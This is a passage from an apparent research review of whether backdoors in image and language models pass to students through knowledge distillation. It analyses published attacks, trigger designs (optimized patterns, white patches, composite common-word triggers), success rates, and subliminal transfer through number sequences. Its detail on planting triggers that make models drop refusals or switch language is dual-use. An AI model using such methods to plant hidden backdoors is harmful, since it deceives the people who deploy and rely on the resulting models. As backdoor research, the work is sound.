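The attack first optimizes a trigger pattern that makes both a clean teacher and its student give the target label. It then trains a new teacher to classify images with this trigger correctly, while a simulated student that learns from the new teacher should still give the target label. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on 1.50% of images in the final teacher and on 77% to almost 100% in nine students. On the ImageNet classes, the rates were 2.12% in the teacher and 53% to 92% in the students.

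The adversarial-perturbation objection applies almost perfectly to this attack. The trigger is designed to fool ordinary classifiers, but the teacher has been trained to resist it. Distillation on clean images does little to pass on that resistance, which leaves the student vulnerable. Backdoor detectors may find nothing in the teacher because it has no backdoor.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge part of this, comparing their trigger to a targeted universal perturbation and suggesting that any accurate model trained on similar data is likely to be vulnerable to it. Their results list an attack success rate (ASR) of 0 for every clean model. A pattern optimized to fool clean models can't have had that effect, so they probably didn't apply the trigger in those tests. When they replaced the optimized pattern with ordinary triggers, including a white patch, the students' ASR never exceeded about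 21% and was usually below 2%.

Wang and Zhao tested the objection with a simplified version that trains the teacher to resist the trigger but leaves out the simulated student. They tried four limits on how much the trigger may change each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255, because Chen and colleagues had not evaluated different limits.

| Largest change per pixel | Target gain on a clean teacher (points) | Resistant teacher's ASR | Students' ASR, three distillation methods |
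|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14.41 | 1.30% | 4% to 5% |
| 16 | 69.68 | 1.40% | 30% to 34% |
| 24 | 87.95 | 1.54% | 61% to 69% |
| 32 | 89.80 | 1.51% | 84% to 88% |

The attack worked on more than half of the images only when the trigger was a strong perturbation by itself. With BackWeak's trigger, which barely affects clean models, the attack success rate on the student models was just over 2%.

The second row also suggests that students inherit some of the teacher's resistance. A gain of 69.68 points means the trigger fooled the clean teacher on roughly 77% of images, but it fooled the resistant teacher's students on only about a third. Simulating the student may help the attacker by making this resistance less likely to pass to students, rather than by passing on a backdoor. In Chen and colleagues' own tests, removing the simulated student reduced the ASR in MobileNet students from nearly 100%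 to between 80% and 84%, and in another type of student from 86% to 31% under logit distillation.

### A plain white patch

The simplest way to answer the objection is to test a trigger that nobody optimized. Wang and Zhao replaced BackWeak's faint pattern with a white square covering about 2% of the image and fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 teacher just as gently. The patch had a target gain of only 0.59 points on the clean teacher, but after fine-tuning, it worked on the teacher for 98.50% of images.

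| Distillation method | MobileNet student's ASR | Student's accuracy | Accuracy of a clean teacher's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 75.26% | 90.12% | 90.33% |
| Feature | 87.49% | 83.47% | 87.73% |
| Relation-based | 91.42% | 88.67% | 89.78% |

This result is hard to explain as an adversarial attack. It is also consistent with the white patch's failure in Chen and colleagues' tests, because they had trained the teacher to ignore the patch and nothing had trained a clean student to respond to it.

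The published test covers one teacher and one student architecture, and it reports the patch's effect on a clean teacher but not on that teacher's students. A separate experiment in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Mitra and Wu, 2025) partly fills that gap. A smaller white patch worked on only 3% to 4% of images in students distilled from a clean teacher on clean CIFAR-10 data, so distillation by itself doesn't seem to make a student sensitive to white squares. The paper also shows that poisoned fitting data can backdoor a student even when the teacher is clean.

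A plain patch would also be more useful to an attacker outside the laboratory because it is easier to print and photograph. Wang and Zhao point out that a universal perturbation has to keep working on unknown networks and after changes in lighting, distance and camera angle, which is difficult for a delicate pattern. However, nobody appears to have tested a patch attack on distilled students in physical conditions. Wang and Zhao also found that cleaning a BackWeak teacher before distilling it can remove the faint-pattern backdoor.

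## When do language-model backdoors pass to students?

The first attack designed to pass a backdoor between language models copied ADBA's approach and has the same weakness. In *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2024) backdoored text classifiers, which sort short texts into classes such as positive and negative reviews. Like ADBA, their attack, ATBA, trains a shadow model alongside the teacher. Triggers are harder to find for text because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. ATBA starts with words that appear only in the target class's training texts and removes the most obvious ones. It then uses the shadow model's gradients to find the few words that best produce the target label.

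Cheng and colleagues' attack had a success rate (ASR) between 60% and almost 100% across five tasks and nine students. On customer reviews, the ASR of ordinary triggers fell from 100% in the teacher to below 20% in the students. But words found only in positive reviews would probably push any classifier toward "positive", and Cheng and colleagues report that their trigger stayed active even when the teacher was clean. When they varied the distillation settings, one student's ASR ranged from about 50% to 90%. It was lowest when the student trained without the teacher's probabilities, so the words alone apparently produced the target label about half the time.

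ATBA also assumes that the user distills on the attacker's dataset and uses the same kind of architecture. A chat model has no fixed list of classes, so an attacker can't simply pick words associated with one of them.

### A trigger made of common words

After finding that six existing backdoors almost never reached the student, De Muri and colleagues designed one for chat models, called T-MTB. Its trigger is a combination of words that are each common in a public dataset the attacker expects people to use for distillation, but that seldom occur in the same prompt. The teacher learns to produce the planted behavior when all the words are present. The main experiments use three-word triggers. In Alpaca, which has 52,000 instructions, each of the chosen words occurs about 3,800 to 5,400 times, but only 128 instructions contain all three.

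An invented example shows how the separate words could carry the backdoor. Suppose the planted behavior is answering in French, and the teacher starts a French answer with probability

$$P(\text{French})=\sigma(-9+4n)$$

where $n$ is the number of trigger words in the prompt and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function from the two-input network. The probability is about 0.01% with no trigger words, 0.7% with one, 27% with two and 95% with all three. Someone who read the teacher's answers to prompts with one trigger word would find French in about one of 150. In logit distillation, the student is trained on that 0.7% every time such a prompt comes up. To match it, the student has to learn that each word adds about 4 to the total. If the student also adds the words' effects together, it will answer in French when it sees all three, even if no training prompt contained more than one.

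A real student might not add the effects this way. It could learn a small increase for each word and nothing extra for the combination, so only an experiment can show whether the full trigger works.

The example also assumes that one trigger word alone has some effect on the teacher. This is plausible because De Muri and colleagues removed every example containing a trigger word from the teacher's ordinary training data, so the teacher was never trained to ignore a trigger word that appears alone.

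The backdoored Llama 3.1 teachers lost little general ability. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they scored 65% to 66%, compared with 68% for the original model. But the teachers trained to answer harmful requests dropped from 55% to about 46% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A user who compared one of these teachers with the original model on that test might become suspicious.

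These figures and those below come from the October 2025 version of the paper. It later appeared as a poster at an April 2026 workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference (ICLR's *Principled Design for Trustworthy AI* lists it). The revised version adds failure cases, possible defenses and more model sizes.

### Switching to French

De Muri and colleagues planted two behaviors, answering in French and answering harmful requests. The table shows the rates, each averaged over three runs, when they chose the trigger for Alpaca and also used Alpaca for distillation.

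| Teacher and student | French: teacher's ASR | French: student's FTR | French: student's ASR | Harmful: teacher's ASR | Harmful: student's FTR | Harmful: student's ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to a 3B Llama | 92.1% | 1.9% | 62.8% | 99.0% | 1.9% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 89.8% | 1.9% | 62.8% | 96.3% | 5.1% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 82.9% | 1.7% | 49.7% | 98.4% | 45.3% | 63.3% |
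| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 89.8% | 4.1% in the teacher, 3.3% in the student | 68.6% | 98.1% | 21.1% | 20.7% |

The French backdoor passed to all four students. They answered between half and two-thirds of triggered messages in French, but fewer than 4% of messages without the trigger. The test messages came from real conversations with ChatGPT. Students of a clean Llama 3.1 teacher almost never answered in French, so distillation alone doesn't cause the behavior. These measurements are more trustworthy than those for harmful requests, because a response's language is much easier to judge than its harmfulness.

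The Mistral student had the highest ASR of the four, although it and the teacher were made by different companies. So the student doesn't need to start from a model closely related to the teacher. The two Llama students had identical ASRs, which could be a coincidence or a copying error in the paper.

However, the Llama 3.1 teacher answered 4.4% of messages in French even without the full trigger added, compared with 0.2% for the clean model. Some of those messages probably contained one or two trigger words by chance. Alpaca has 128 instructions with all three words, and a teacher with an ASR of 92.1% would probably answer many of them in French, so the student may have trained on dozens of examples of the backdoor that a user could find by reading enough of the data. De Muri and colleagues attribute most of the transfer to prompts with just one trigger word, so these examples probably don't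 explain all of it.

### Answering harmful requests

The safety backdoor passed less reliably. With the trigger present, both Llama students answered about a quarter of harmful requests, compared with 96% to 99% for their teachers. The trigger does work in these students, since they answered 1.9% and 5.1% without it.

For the Llama 3.1 pair, the student of a clean teacher answered 10% of harmful requests without any trigger, while the backdoored teacher's student answered 1.9%. The backdoored teacher had trained on many examples of refusing harmful requests, and its student seems to have learned some of that behavior. A user who tested both students without the trigger would conclude that the backdoored one was safer.

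The backdoor that makes the teacher less likely to refuse may transfer more weakly because the fitting data gives it little to change. Nearly all of Alpaca's instructions are harmless, so a chat model almost never refuses them even without the trigger word. A trigger word that makes the teacher more likely to answer in French, by contrast, can have that effect on any prompt. The student's safety training also counteracts the refusal backdoor but not the French one.

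The other two pairs are much weaker evidence of inheritance. The Mistral student answered 20.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 21.1% without it, so it has no working backdoor. The Qwen student has the highest ASR in the table for harmful requests, 63.3%, but it answered 45.3% of them without the trigger, so most of that ASR reflects a general loss of refusals. The 18 points added by the trigger could come from a partly inherited backdoor, or from three stray words confusing a student whose refusals are already unreliable. Testing the trigger on the student of a clean Qwen teacher would help separate these explanations, but the comparison across model families includes only backdoored teachers and their students.

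De Muri and colleagues acknowledge that the Qwen and Mistral students became unsafe even without the trigger. They still conclude that their main results generalize to other model families. This conclusion is fair for French, but for harmful requests only the Llama 2 pair clearly supports it.

Distillation can weaken a student's refusals even without a backdoor. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* trained students on a teacher's safe refusals, but attempts to get harmful answers from them then succeeded up to 16.6 percentage points more often. Removing refusals of borderline requests from the training data reduced this effect and sometimes reversed it.

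The ASR also depended heavily on the user's training settings. De Muri and colleagues call their attack robust to these settings, but the ASR for harmful requests in Llama 3.1 students ranged from 11.0% to 78.9%. The highest figure came with a high learning rate that also damaged the student, cutting its MMLU score from 60% to 38% and raising its false trigger rate (FTR) to 18.0%. A result with LoRA, a common method that trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights, is more worrying because a user could notice almost nothing. With one LoRA setting, the ASR was 48.2%, twice the main result, while the FTR was 3.7% and the MMLU score was still 58%.

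For French, the ASR ranged from 28.1% to 80.5%, and the FTR never exceeded 4.0%. So the settings change how strongly this backdoor passes but don't remove it.

### When the user chooses another dataset

An attacker can guess wrong about which data the user will distill on. De Muri and colleagues tested this case by choosing the trigger for Alpaca and then distilling on three other datasets. One was ShareGPT, which contains conversations people had with ChatGPT, and the other two contain programming tasks and mathematics problems. The table gives results for the Llama 3.1 pair.

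| User's dataset | French FTR | French ASR | Harmful FTR | Harmful ASR | Harmful FTR, clean teacher's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, as expected | 1.9% | 62.8% | 1.9% | 23.9% | 10% |
| ShareGPT | 3.5% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 7.8% | 9% |
| Programming | 1.9% | 50.2% | 2.3% | 8.9% | 9% |
| Mathematics | 0.2% | 10.6% | 15.8% | 24.0% | 20% |

The French backdoor passed at least weakly on every dataset, and on programming tasks it was nearly as strong as on Alpaca. The paper attributes this to all four datasets being in English and sharing many common words. Programming tasks contain two of the three Alpaca trigger words especially often, which fits the high ASR there.

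The results for harmful requests are much weaker. On ShareGPT and programming tasks, the trigger raised the rate of harmful answers by about 6 points, to 7.8% and 8.9%. The clean teacher's students answered about 9% of harmful requests without any trigger. The backdoor seems to have passed, since the trigger changed the students' behavior, but it would give an attacker no more harmful answers than a clean teacher's student would. On mathematics, the ASR of 24.0% nearly matches the result on Alpaca, but most of it comes from mathematics data weakening the students' refusals.

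The choice of trigger limits this kind of transfer. When De Muri and colleagues chose trigger words from the mathematics data, the French backdoor passed poorly to students distilled on other subjects, where mathematical terms are rare.

An attacker can prepare for several datasets by giving the teacher a separate trigger for each. Adding a second trigger, for ShareGPT, raised the ASR for harmful requests on ShareGPT from 7.8% to 37.7%. Adding a third, for programming, raised it to 59.9%, perhaps because these two triggers share a word. But the ASR on Alpaca fell from 23.9% to 13.8% with the second trigger and was 16.9% with the third.

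The tests behind these comparisons inserted the words from all of the triggers into each request, so a teacher prepared for three datasets was tested with more trigger words than a teacher prepared for one. Some of the improvement may come from the longer test trigger. An attacker who used only one of the triggers might also get worse results than those reported.

Preparing the teacher for a dataset didn't always help, either. When the teacher was prepared with triggers for all four datasets, students distilled on mathematics answered in French only 0.8% of the time, compared with 10.6% when it was prepared for Alpaca alone.

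### Full probabilities or only text

De Muri and colleagues used only logit distillation, so their results don't show whether the same backdoor would survive copying from text alone. Mansurov and colleagues tested both methods. They built their trigger from common words in the same way, and their teacher refuses when the trigger appears.

Their experiment compares four ways to distill the same teacher. The student trains either on text the teacher wrote or on the teacher's probabilities, and the prompts are either 3,000 questions from Dolly or 3,000 requests to continue a list of numbers. It covers two model families, each with a student the same size as the teacher and a smaller student. The table shows how often each model refused a triggered request.

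| Student | Before distillation | Numbers, text only | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text only | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B, same size as teacher | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4B, same size as teacher | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |

The Gemma 4B student refused 85.5% of triggered requests after logit distillation on Dolly and 1.5% after sequence distillation on the same prompts. Without the trigger, the students trained by logit distillation on Dolly refused about 4% to 6% of requests, so they hadn't started refusing everything.

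Smaller students inherited less in both families. Size may not be the only reason, because students the same size as the teacher also started from the teacher's pre-backdoor weights. A student that starts there may need only a small change to reproduce what the teacher learned. The French backdoor's transfer from Llama to Mistral shows that shared weights aren't always necessary, but they could still help.

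Mansurov and colleagues, like De Muri and colleagues before them, found that a backdoor with a composite trigger can pass to students through logit distillation. Only the later paper tested whether it passes through text alone, and it did not. Mansurov and colleagues describe the earlier work as sequence distillation, but the students in that work also learned from full probabilities, so the two papers' results do not conflict.

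The difference between the two methods comes partly from the amount of data, because a slightly raised probability seldom shows in sampled text. With enough samples, the two methods should teach the student the same thing. At any position in a text, let $p_T$ and $p_S$ be the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. If the teacher picks tokens at random according to $p_T$, the student's average loss on them is

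$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_T}\big[-\log p_S(v)\big]=H(p_T)+\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)$$

The first term on the right, $H(p_T)$, measures how unpredictable the teacher's choice is, and the student can't change it. The second is the divergence that logit distillation minimizes. Sequence distillation therefore pushes the student in the same direction on average, but with much more noise. A student trained on millions of stolen answers might inherit a backdoor that didn't show up with 3,000 answers, unless the service always returned its most likely answer.

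Mansurov and colleagues also trained the student to match the teacher's scores for its 1,000 most likely tokens at every position, which is more information than most services provide.

When a backdoor seems to pass through text alone, the teacher may have been showing the backdoored behavior even without the trigger. An informal experiment, *can you transfer a backdoor with subliminal learning*, gave a teacher a trigger word that made it talk about owls, then trained students on text the teacher wrote without the trigger. The students picked up some preference for owls, but several of the teacher's answers had also mentioned owls. Although the experimenter filtered those answers out, they suggest that the backdoor was affecting the teacher's ordinary text too. The students may have learned a general interest in owls rather than the trigger.

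### Exam knowledge passes through text

Text-only distillation failed to pass on the backdoor, but it did pass on what a teacher had learned from an exam. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on ARC-Challenge, the science exam they also used with number lists, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They then distilled these teachers in the same four ways, with no exam questions in the fitting data.

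On ARC-Challenge, the smaller Qwen student scored 57.3% after training on the exam-trained teacher's answers to Dolly questions, compared with 49.2% for an identical student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers. Training on the exam-trained teacher's probabilities instead gave no further advantage (56.7%). For the backdoor, switching from text to probabilities raised this student's refusal rate from 0% to 19%.

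The GPQA results are weaker. The students' average score rose from 26.3% to 31.1% with either kind of Dolly distillation, but the test has only 198 questions, and random guessing would get about 25%. That gain is about ten more correct answers, which is less than twice the typical chance error for one student's score. With number lists, the smaller Qwen student answered only three more questions correctly with the exam-trained teacher than with an ordinary one. The GPQA teachers had also trained on the test questions, so any gain would come partly from memorized answers.

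The Gemma students barely improved on ARC-Challenge, which Mansurov and colleagues attribute to their already high scores. A simpler explanation is that the Gemma teacher hadn't gained any measurable exam knowledge to pass on. It scored 88.6% after training on the exam, slightly below the 89.4% it had scored before.

Even the Qwen gain may partly reflect a habit of answering multiple-choice questions in the expected format, rather than knowledge of science. The teacher was trained to answer in one fixed format, which the test also used. The smaller student gained about eight points over its control, while the exam training had raised the teacher's own score by only seven.

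### Why exact matching found nothing

Exact matching missed all of the students' refusals, even though the Gemma student refused 85.5% of the time according to the language-model judge. Exact matching works for teachers because they trained on the planted sentence and repeat it nearly word for word. On the teachers' answers, it agreed with the judge to within one percentage point.

The students' probabilities explain why exact matching fails for them. Mansurov and colleagues measured how likely each model was to produce the planted sentence, one token at a time, when the trigger was present. After logit distillation on Dolly, the Gemma 4B student's average log-probability per token was $-0.58$, which corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-0.58}\approx 56\%$. Before distillation it was $-3.20$, or about 4%. The student had moved a long way toward the planted sentence. But a sentence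 of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 56%, has a total probability of

$$0.56^{20}\approx 0.00001$$

or about one in 100,000. A student can therefore refuse most triggered requests and still almost never produce the exact sentence.

Sequence distillation on Dolly also raised the typical probability, from 4% to about 25%, although that student hardly ever refused. The rise may be a faint trace of the backdoor, which would fit the argument that text carries the same signal with more noise. It could also be an effect of training on Dolly, which can't be ruled out without a student of a clean teacher for comparison.

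Searching for common phrases such as an apology misses some refusals and counts some answers that aren't refusals. The students refused in many ways, sometimes treating a harmless request as dangerous. With the rare triggers, the Qwen student sometimes called the trigger a mistake in the request, which a user could easily take for sensible checking of the input.

With the composite trigger, students often replied that they didn't understand the question, and the judge counted these replies as refusals. The trigger puts three random words in the middle of a sentence, which makes it ungrammatical, so some of the replies could be ordinary confusion. The models before distillation almost never responded this way to the same prompts, which shows that distillation caused the change. But a student of a clean teacher might also have become more easily confused, so the comparison doesn't show that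 the backdoor caused it. With single runs, differences of a few points mean little, though chance can hardly explain a gap between 1.5% and 85.5%. Inserting three other common words into the same requests would show how much of that gap depends on the trigger.

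## Does entanglement or trigger frequency decide what a student inherits?

If trigger frequency determines what a student inherits, changing the data used to train the student should change the result even with the same teacher. A backdoor shouldn't transfer at all if its trigger never appears in that data, whole or in pieces. If entanglement determines what the student inherits, changing how the teacher learned the backdoor should change the result even with the same training data for the student, and a backdoor could transfer without its trigger ever appearing.

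Many of the comparisons so far changed both entanglement and trigger frequency at once. De Muri and colleagues' common-word trigger passed to the student where six older triggers had failed, but they also used a different teacher, trained on different examples. The entangled watermarks are clearer evidence because Jia and colleagues changed how the owner planted the watermark and kept the thief's queries the same.

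### A toy model of both accounts

The model below is only an illustration, and its output is a single number. The teacher computes

$$y=c+bt$$

where $c$ is the ordinary signal, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. The trigger variable $t$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of $c$. The planted behavior adds $b$ to the output whenever the trigger is present.

The student computes $w_c c+w_t t$ and chooses its two weights to minimize

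$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-w_c c-w_t t)^2\big]+k\,(w_c^2+w_t^2)$$

This is ridge regression. The penalty $k$ discourages large weights, and it stands in for the way training tends to leave alone whatever the data gives it little reason to change. Because $c$ averages zero and is independent of $t$, each weight has its own equation. Setting the derivative for $w_t$ to zero gives $p(b-w_t)=k\,w_t$, and so

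$$w_t=\frac{p}{p+k}\,b$$

The student therefore learns the share $p/(p+k)$ of the backdoor. A stronger backdoor doesn't raise that share, because the formula doesn't include $b$. When $k=0.01$, the student also learns about 99% of the ordinary signal at any trigger frequency, so a test on ordinary inputs wouldn't show how much of the backdoor it had learned.

To model entanglement, suppose the student has only the combined feature $z=c+bt$, not $c$ and $t$ separately. Its output is $wz$, and since $y=z$, the best weight is $w=\mathbb{E}[z^2]/(\mathbb{E}[z^2]+k)$. If the trigger never appears in the fitting data, $z$ is always $+1$ or $-1$, and $w=1/1.01$, or about 0.99. Adding the trigger later moves the student's output by $wb$, which is about 99% of the planted behavior.

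| Trigger frequency $p$ | Share of $b$ learned, separate features | Share of $b$ learned, only $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 9% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 91% | 99% |

The last column depends almost entirely on the assumption that the student rebuilds $z$. When $t$ is always 0, $z$ and $c$ are the same number, so the student can fit the data equally well with either. A student that has both features splits the weight evenly between them and learns just under half of $b$. A student that builds only $c$ learns nothing about the trigger, which is roughly what happened to the copy of the two-input network.

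Without the trigger, a clean teacher that computes $y=c$ gives the same answers as the backdoored teacher. A student that can use only $z$ would therefore respond to the trigger just as strongly after copying the clean teacher, so its response comes from the feature rather than from the teacher's answers. This happens in transfer learning, where the student receives $z$ ready-made in the frozen layers, and with universal adversarial perturbations, which exploit features that any network trained on the task will build. In ordinary distillation, though, entanglement can help a backdoor pass to the student only if it changes the teacher's answers on the fitting data.

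### Changing how the teacher learned the backdoor

Wang and Zhao tested this by planting the same BackWeak backdoor in CIFAR-10 teachers at different learning rates. They fine-tuned each teacher on triggered images, then distilled it into a MobileNet student on clean images.

| Size of the fine-tuning steps | Teacher's ASR | Teacher's accuracy | Student's ASR, logit | Student's ASR, feature | Student's ASR, relation-based |
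|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 100.00% | 91.17% | 3.64% | 4.06% | 4.33% |
| 10 times smaller | 100.00% | 89.52% | 33.52% | 13.43% | 7.89% |
| 100 times smaller | 99.87% | 87.17% | 97.43% | 98.67% | 98.53% |

Neither trigger frequency nor the teacher's attack success rate (ASR) can explain these differences, since the trigger is absent from the fitting data in every row and the teacher's ASR hardly changes. With the largest steps, the student's ASR after logit distillation is about the same as for students of a clean teacher, so the backdoor did not transfer.

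Wang and Zhao explain the result by entanglement, but they never measured how many features the backdoor shared with the ordinary task. They did measure accuracy, which fell by four points between the first row and the last, so gentle fine-tuning evidently changed the teacher's answers on clean images, as the toy model requires. The change isn't an obvious bias toward the target label. In the main experiment, subtracting the trigger's target gain from its success rate implies that the BackWeak teacher assigned the target label to about 11% of clean images, close to the correct 10%. The part of the change that taught the student the backdoor must therefore lie mostly in the probabilities below the top answer.

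A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Wang and Zhao normally flip and crop the trigger pattern at random while planting the backdoor. Without this step on ImageNet-50, the teacher's ASR barely changed, from 99.78% to 99.23%, but the ASR of the student trained by logit distillation fell from 72.61% to 27.62%. They think that a teacher trained on one fixed pattern learns a narrow response to those exact pixels, separate from everything else it does.

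A third experiment fits less well. Doubling the limit on the trigger's strength cut the ImageNet-50 student's ASR from 72.61% to 42.80%. Wang and Zhao attribute the drop to a stronger trigger being easier to separate from the image's own features. But doubling the limit again raised the student's ASR to 67.38%, so either the explanation is incomplete or the results vary a lot from run to run.

### Changing how often the trigger words appear

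De Muri and colleagues instead kept the teacher fixed and varied the data. They removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of the three trigger words, distilled a student on the rest, and then repeated the distillation with more and more of the removed instructions put back. The students' ASR rose as the trigger words returned, both for answering in French and for answering harmful requests.

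De Muri and colleagues also restored the instructions in groups to see which ones mattered, starting with those that contained all three words, then two, then one. The single-word instructions were important for strong transfer. They were also by far the largest group, so they may have mattered because one word is enough to teach the student something, or only because there were more of them. Either way, students learned much of the backdoor from prompts on which the teacher would rarely have displayed it.

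Adding the instructions back also increased the amount of fitting data, possibly by up to about a third, judging from the word counts that De Muri and colleagues report. Removing an equal number of unrelated instructions would have controlled for this, though size alone is unlikely to explain such a consistent trend.

Another of their results is hard to explain by frequency alone. Single-word triggers for harmful requests transferred poorly, even though a single common word would appear in thousands of instructions and should be the best trigger if only frequency mattered. Drawing the trigger words from a larger pool, so that the teacher learns several composite triggers, could raise the student's ASR. These variations change what the teacher learns as well as the student's training data.

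De Muri and colleagues also compared six ways of choosing the words, from very common ones to words that never occur in the dataset. More frequent words tended to transfer better, most clearly for French, but no method was best on every dataset. Each choice of words needed a newly backdoored teacher, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with restored instructions.

### Four triggers compared

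Mansurov and colleagues planted the same refusal backdoor with four different triggers and distilled each teacher on the same prompts. The table shows how often students the same size as their teachers refused triggered requests after logit distillation.

| Trigger | Gemma 4B, number sequences | Gemma 4B, Dolly | Qwen 1.7B, number sequences | Qwen 1.7B, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up word | 10.5% | 41.5% | 8.0% | 16.5% |
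| First number | 35.0% | 44.0% | 7.0% | 10.5% |
| Second number | 16.0% | 46.0% | 15.0% | 17.0% |
| Three common words | 2.0% | 85.5% | 9.0% | 69.0% |

On Dolly, the common words clearly did best in both families, as the frequency account predicts. But the made-up word reached 41.5% in the Gemma student, 37.5 points more than without the trigger. The whole word is very unlikely to occur in 3,000 ordinary questions. A tokenizer would split it into pieces that might occur there, so the frequency account could still hold if those pieces carried the backdoor. But the same explanation could be given for nearly any trigger, and the account would then predict very little.

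On number sequences, the order reversed for Gemma. The first numeric trigger reached 35.0%, while the common words did nothing. Mansurov and colleagues had included numeric triggers because they expected them to suit this kind of data. The sequences contain only numbers below 1,000, so neither five-digit trigger could appear whole, but their digits appear constantly. The other results weaken the case that frequency explains the first number's success. The second number reached only 16.0%, although its digits are just as common, and the made-up word reached 10.5%, although the teacher's continuations contained no letters. In Qwen, the first number did slightly worse than the common words.

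These are single runs, and repeated runs of a comparable experiment on number sequences, described below, gave success rates from 15% to almost 39%, so a 19-point gap between two numeric triggers could be chance. The gap between 41.5% and 85.5% on Dolly is less likely to be chance, particularly because common words also did best in the other three students. However, each trigger had its own teacher, and nobody checked whether the four backdoors were equally entangled.

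### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Trigger frequency is not a factor in *subliminal learning*, where a trait passes from one model to another through data with no visible connection to it. Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes their main experiment, in which a language model instructed to love owls writes number sequences. A second copy of the same model, fine-tuned on those numbers, then also prefers owls.

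The effect can be very large. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), a Qwen student chose cats in 91.1% of its answers after training on numbers from a teacher biased toward cats, compared with 2.9% for a student of an unbiased teacher. But the effect is unreliable: *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher's preference came from a prompt. Demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

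Schrodi and colleagues traced much of the signal to *divergence tokens*, the few positions in a text where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that leaving those positions out of the student's training mostly removed the transfer, even though the student still trained on nearly all of the teacher's text.

Blank and colleagues found that the teacher's instruction to prefer owls acts much like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activations. This direction changes what the model says about animals and, slightly, which numbers it picks. When they removed the direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on students disappeared. When they added it to a teacher that had no instruction, students still acquired the preference. Undoing the corresponding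 change inside a trained student removed more than half of its new preference.

This is a fairly pure case of entanglement, since a single internal direction serves both the trait and the unrelated task. It also explains why some traits don't transfer. Across 16 animals, preferences tended to transfer when their steering vector could make the model express them directly, with a correlation of 0.75. However, a steering vector is always active, unlike a backdoor, and Mansurov and colleagues expected this difference to stop sparse backdoors from passing through number sequences.

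### A backdoor carried by numbers

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a backdoor can also pass this way. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen teacher to answer in French when the prompt contained a woman's name, and in English otherwise. The teacher then continued about 90,000 number sequences, which contained no names or French. The students started from the same base model and learned to match the teacher's probabilities over only the 29 tokens that can occur in a number sequence, so they were not trained on any small probabilities the teacher gave to French words.

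| Prompts | Teacher answers in French | Student answers in French |
|---|---|---|
| Women's names used to train the teacher | 95.5% | 23.5% |
| Other women's names | 95.1% | 20.2% |
| Men's names, or no name | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The figures are averages over three runs, in which the students' rates for the first row ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. The students also answered in French 17.3% of the time when the prompt had a new wording. They had clearly learned a rule about names, not just a general tendency to answer in French.

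This is the strongest evidence against the idea that a trigger has to occur in the fitting data. The trigger never appears there, and numbers contain no pieces of a name. But the base model could already recognize both the trigger category and French, so the student only had to learn to connect them. A made-up word might be harder to inherit this way, although Mansurov and colleagues' made-up word raised refusals by 8 points in the Gemma student distilled on number sequences, which hints that it can happen.

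With enough text, the backdoor passed to a student even without the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues trained one student this way on 4.5 million number sequences. It began to answer in French only after about 3.4 million examples, and its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5% by the end of training. This supports the prediction that enough text can make up for missing probabilities, but the evidence comes from a single student whose data came entirely from number prompts.

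### When the student needs the same base model

The students that learned from numbers nearly all started from the same base model as their teacher. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason, which a simplified version can show. Let $\theta_0$ be the base model's weights and $\theta_0+\delta$ the teacher's, where $\delta$ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On an input $x$, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $J(x)\delta$, where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student that starts from $\theta_0$ takes one small step of size $\eta$ toward the teacher's outputs, using squared error. Its weights change by $\Delta=\eta\,\mathbb{E}[J(x)^{\top}J(x)\,\delta]$, and so

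$$\delta^{\top}\Delta=\eta\;\mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\,\delta\|^2\ \ge 0$$

The student's change never points away from the teacher's. How far the student moves in the teacher's direction depends on the average squared difference between the outputs of the teacher and the base model on the fitting data. That data can be about any topic, as long as the trait changes the outputs on it. If the student starts from a different point, its derivatives differ and the guarantee no longer holds. The argument covers only the first step, and moving toward $\delta$ overall doesn't guarantee that the student picks up any particular behavior.

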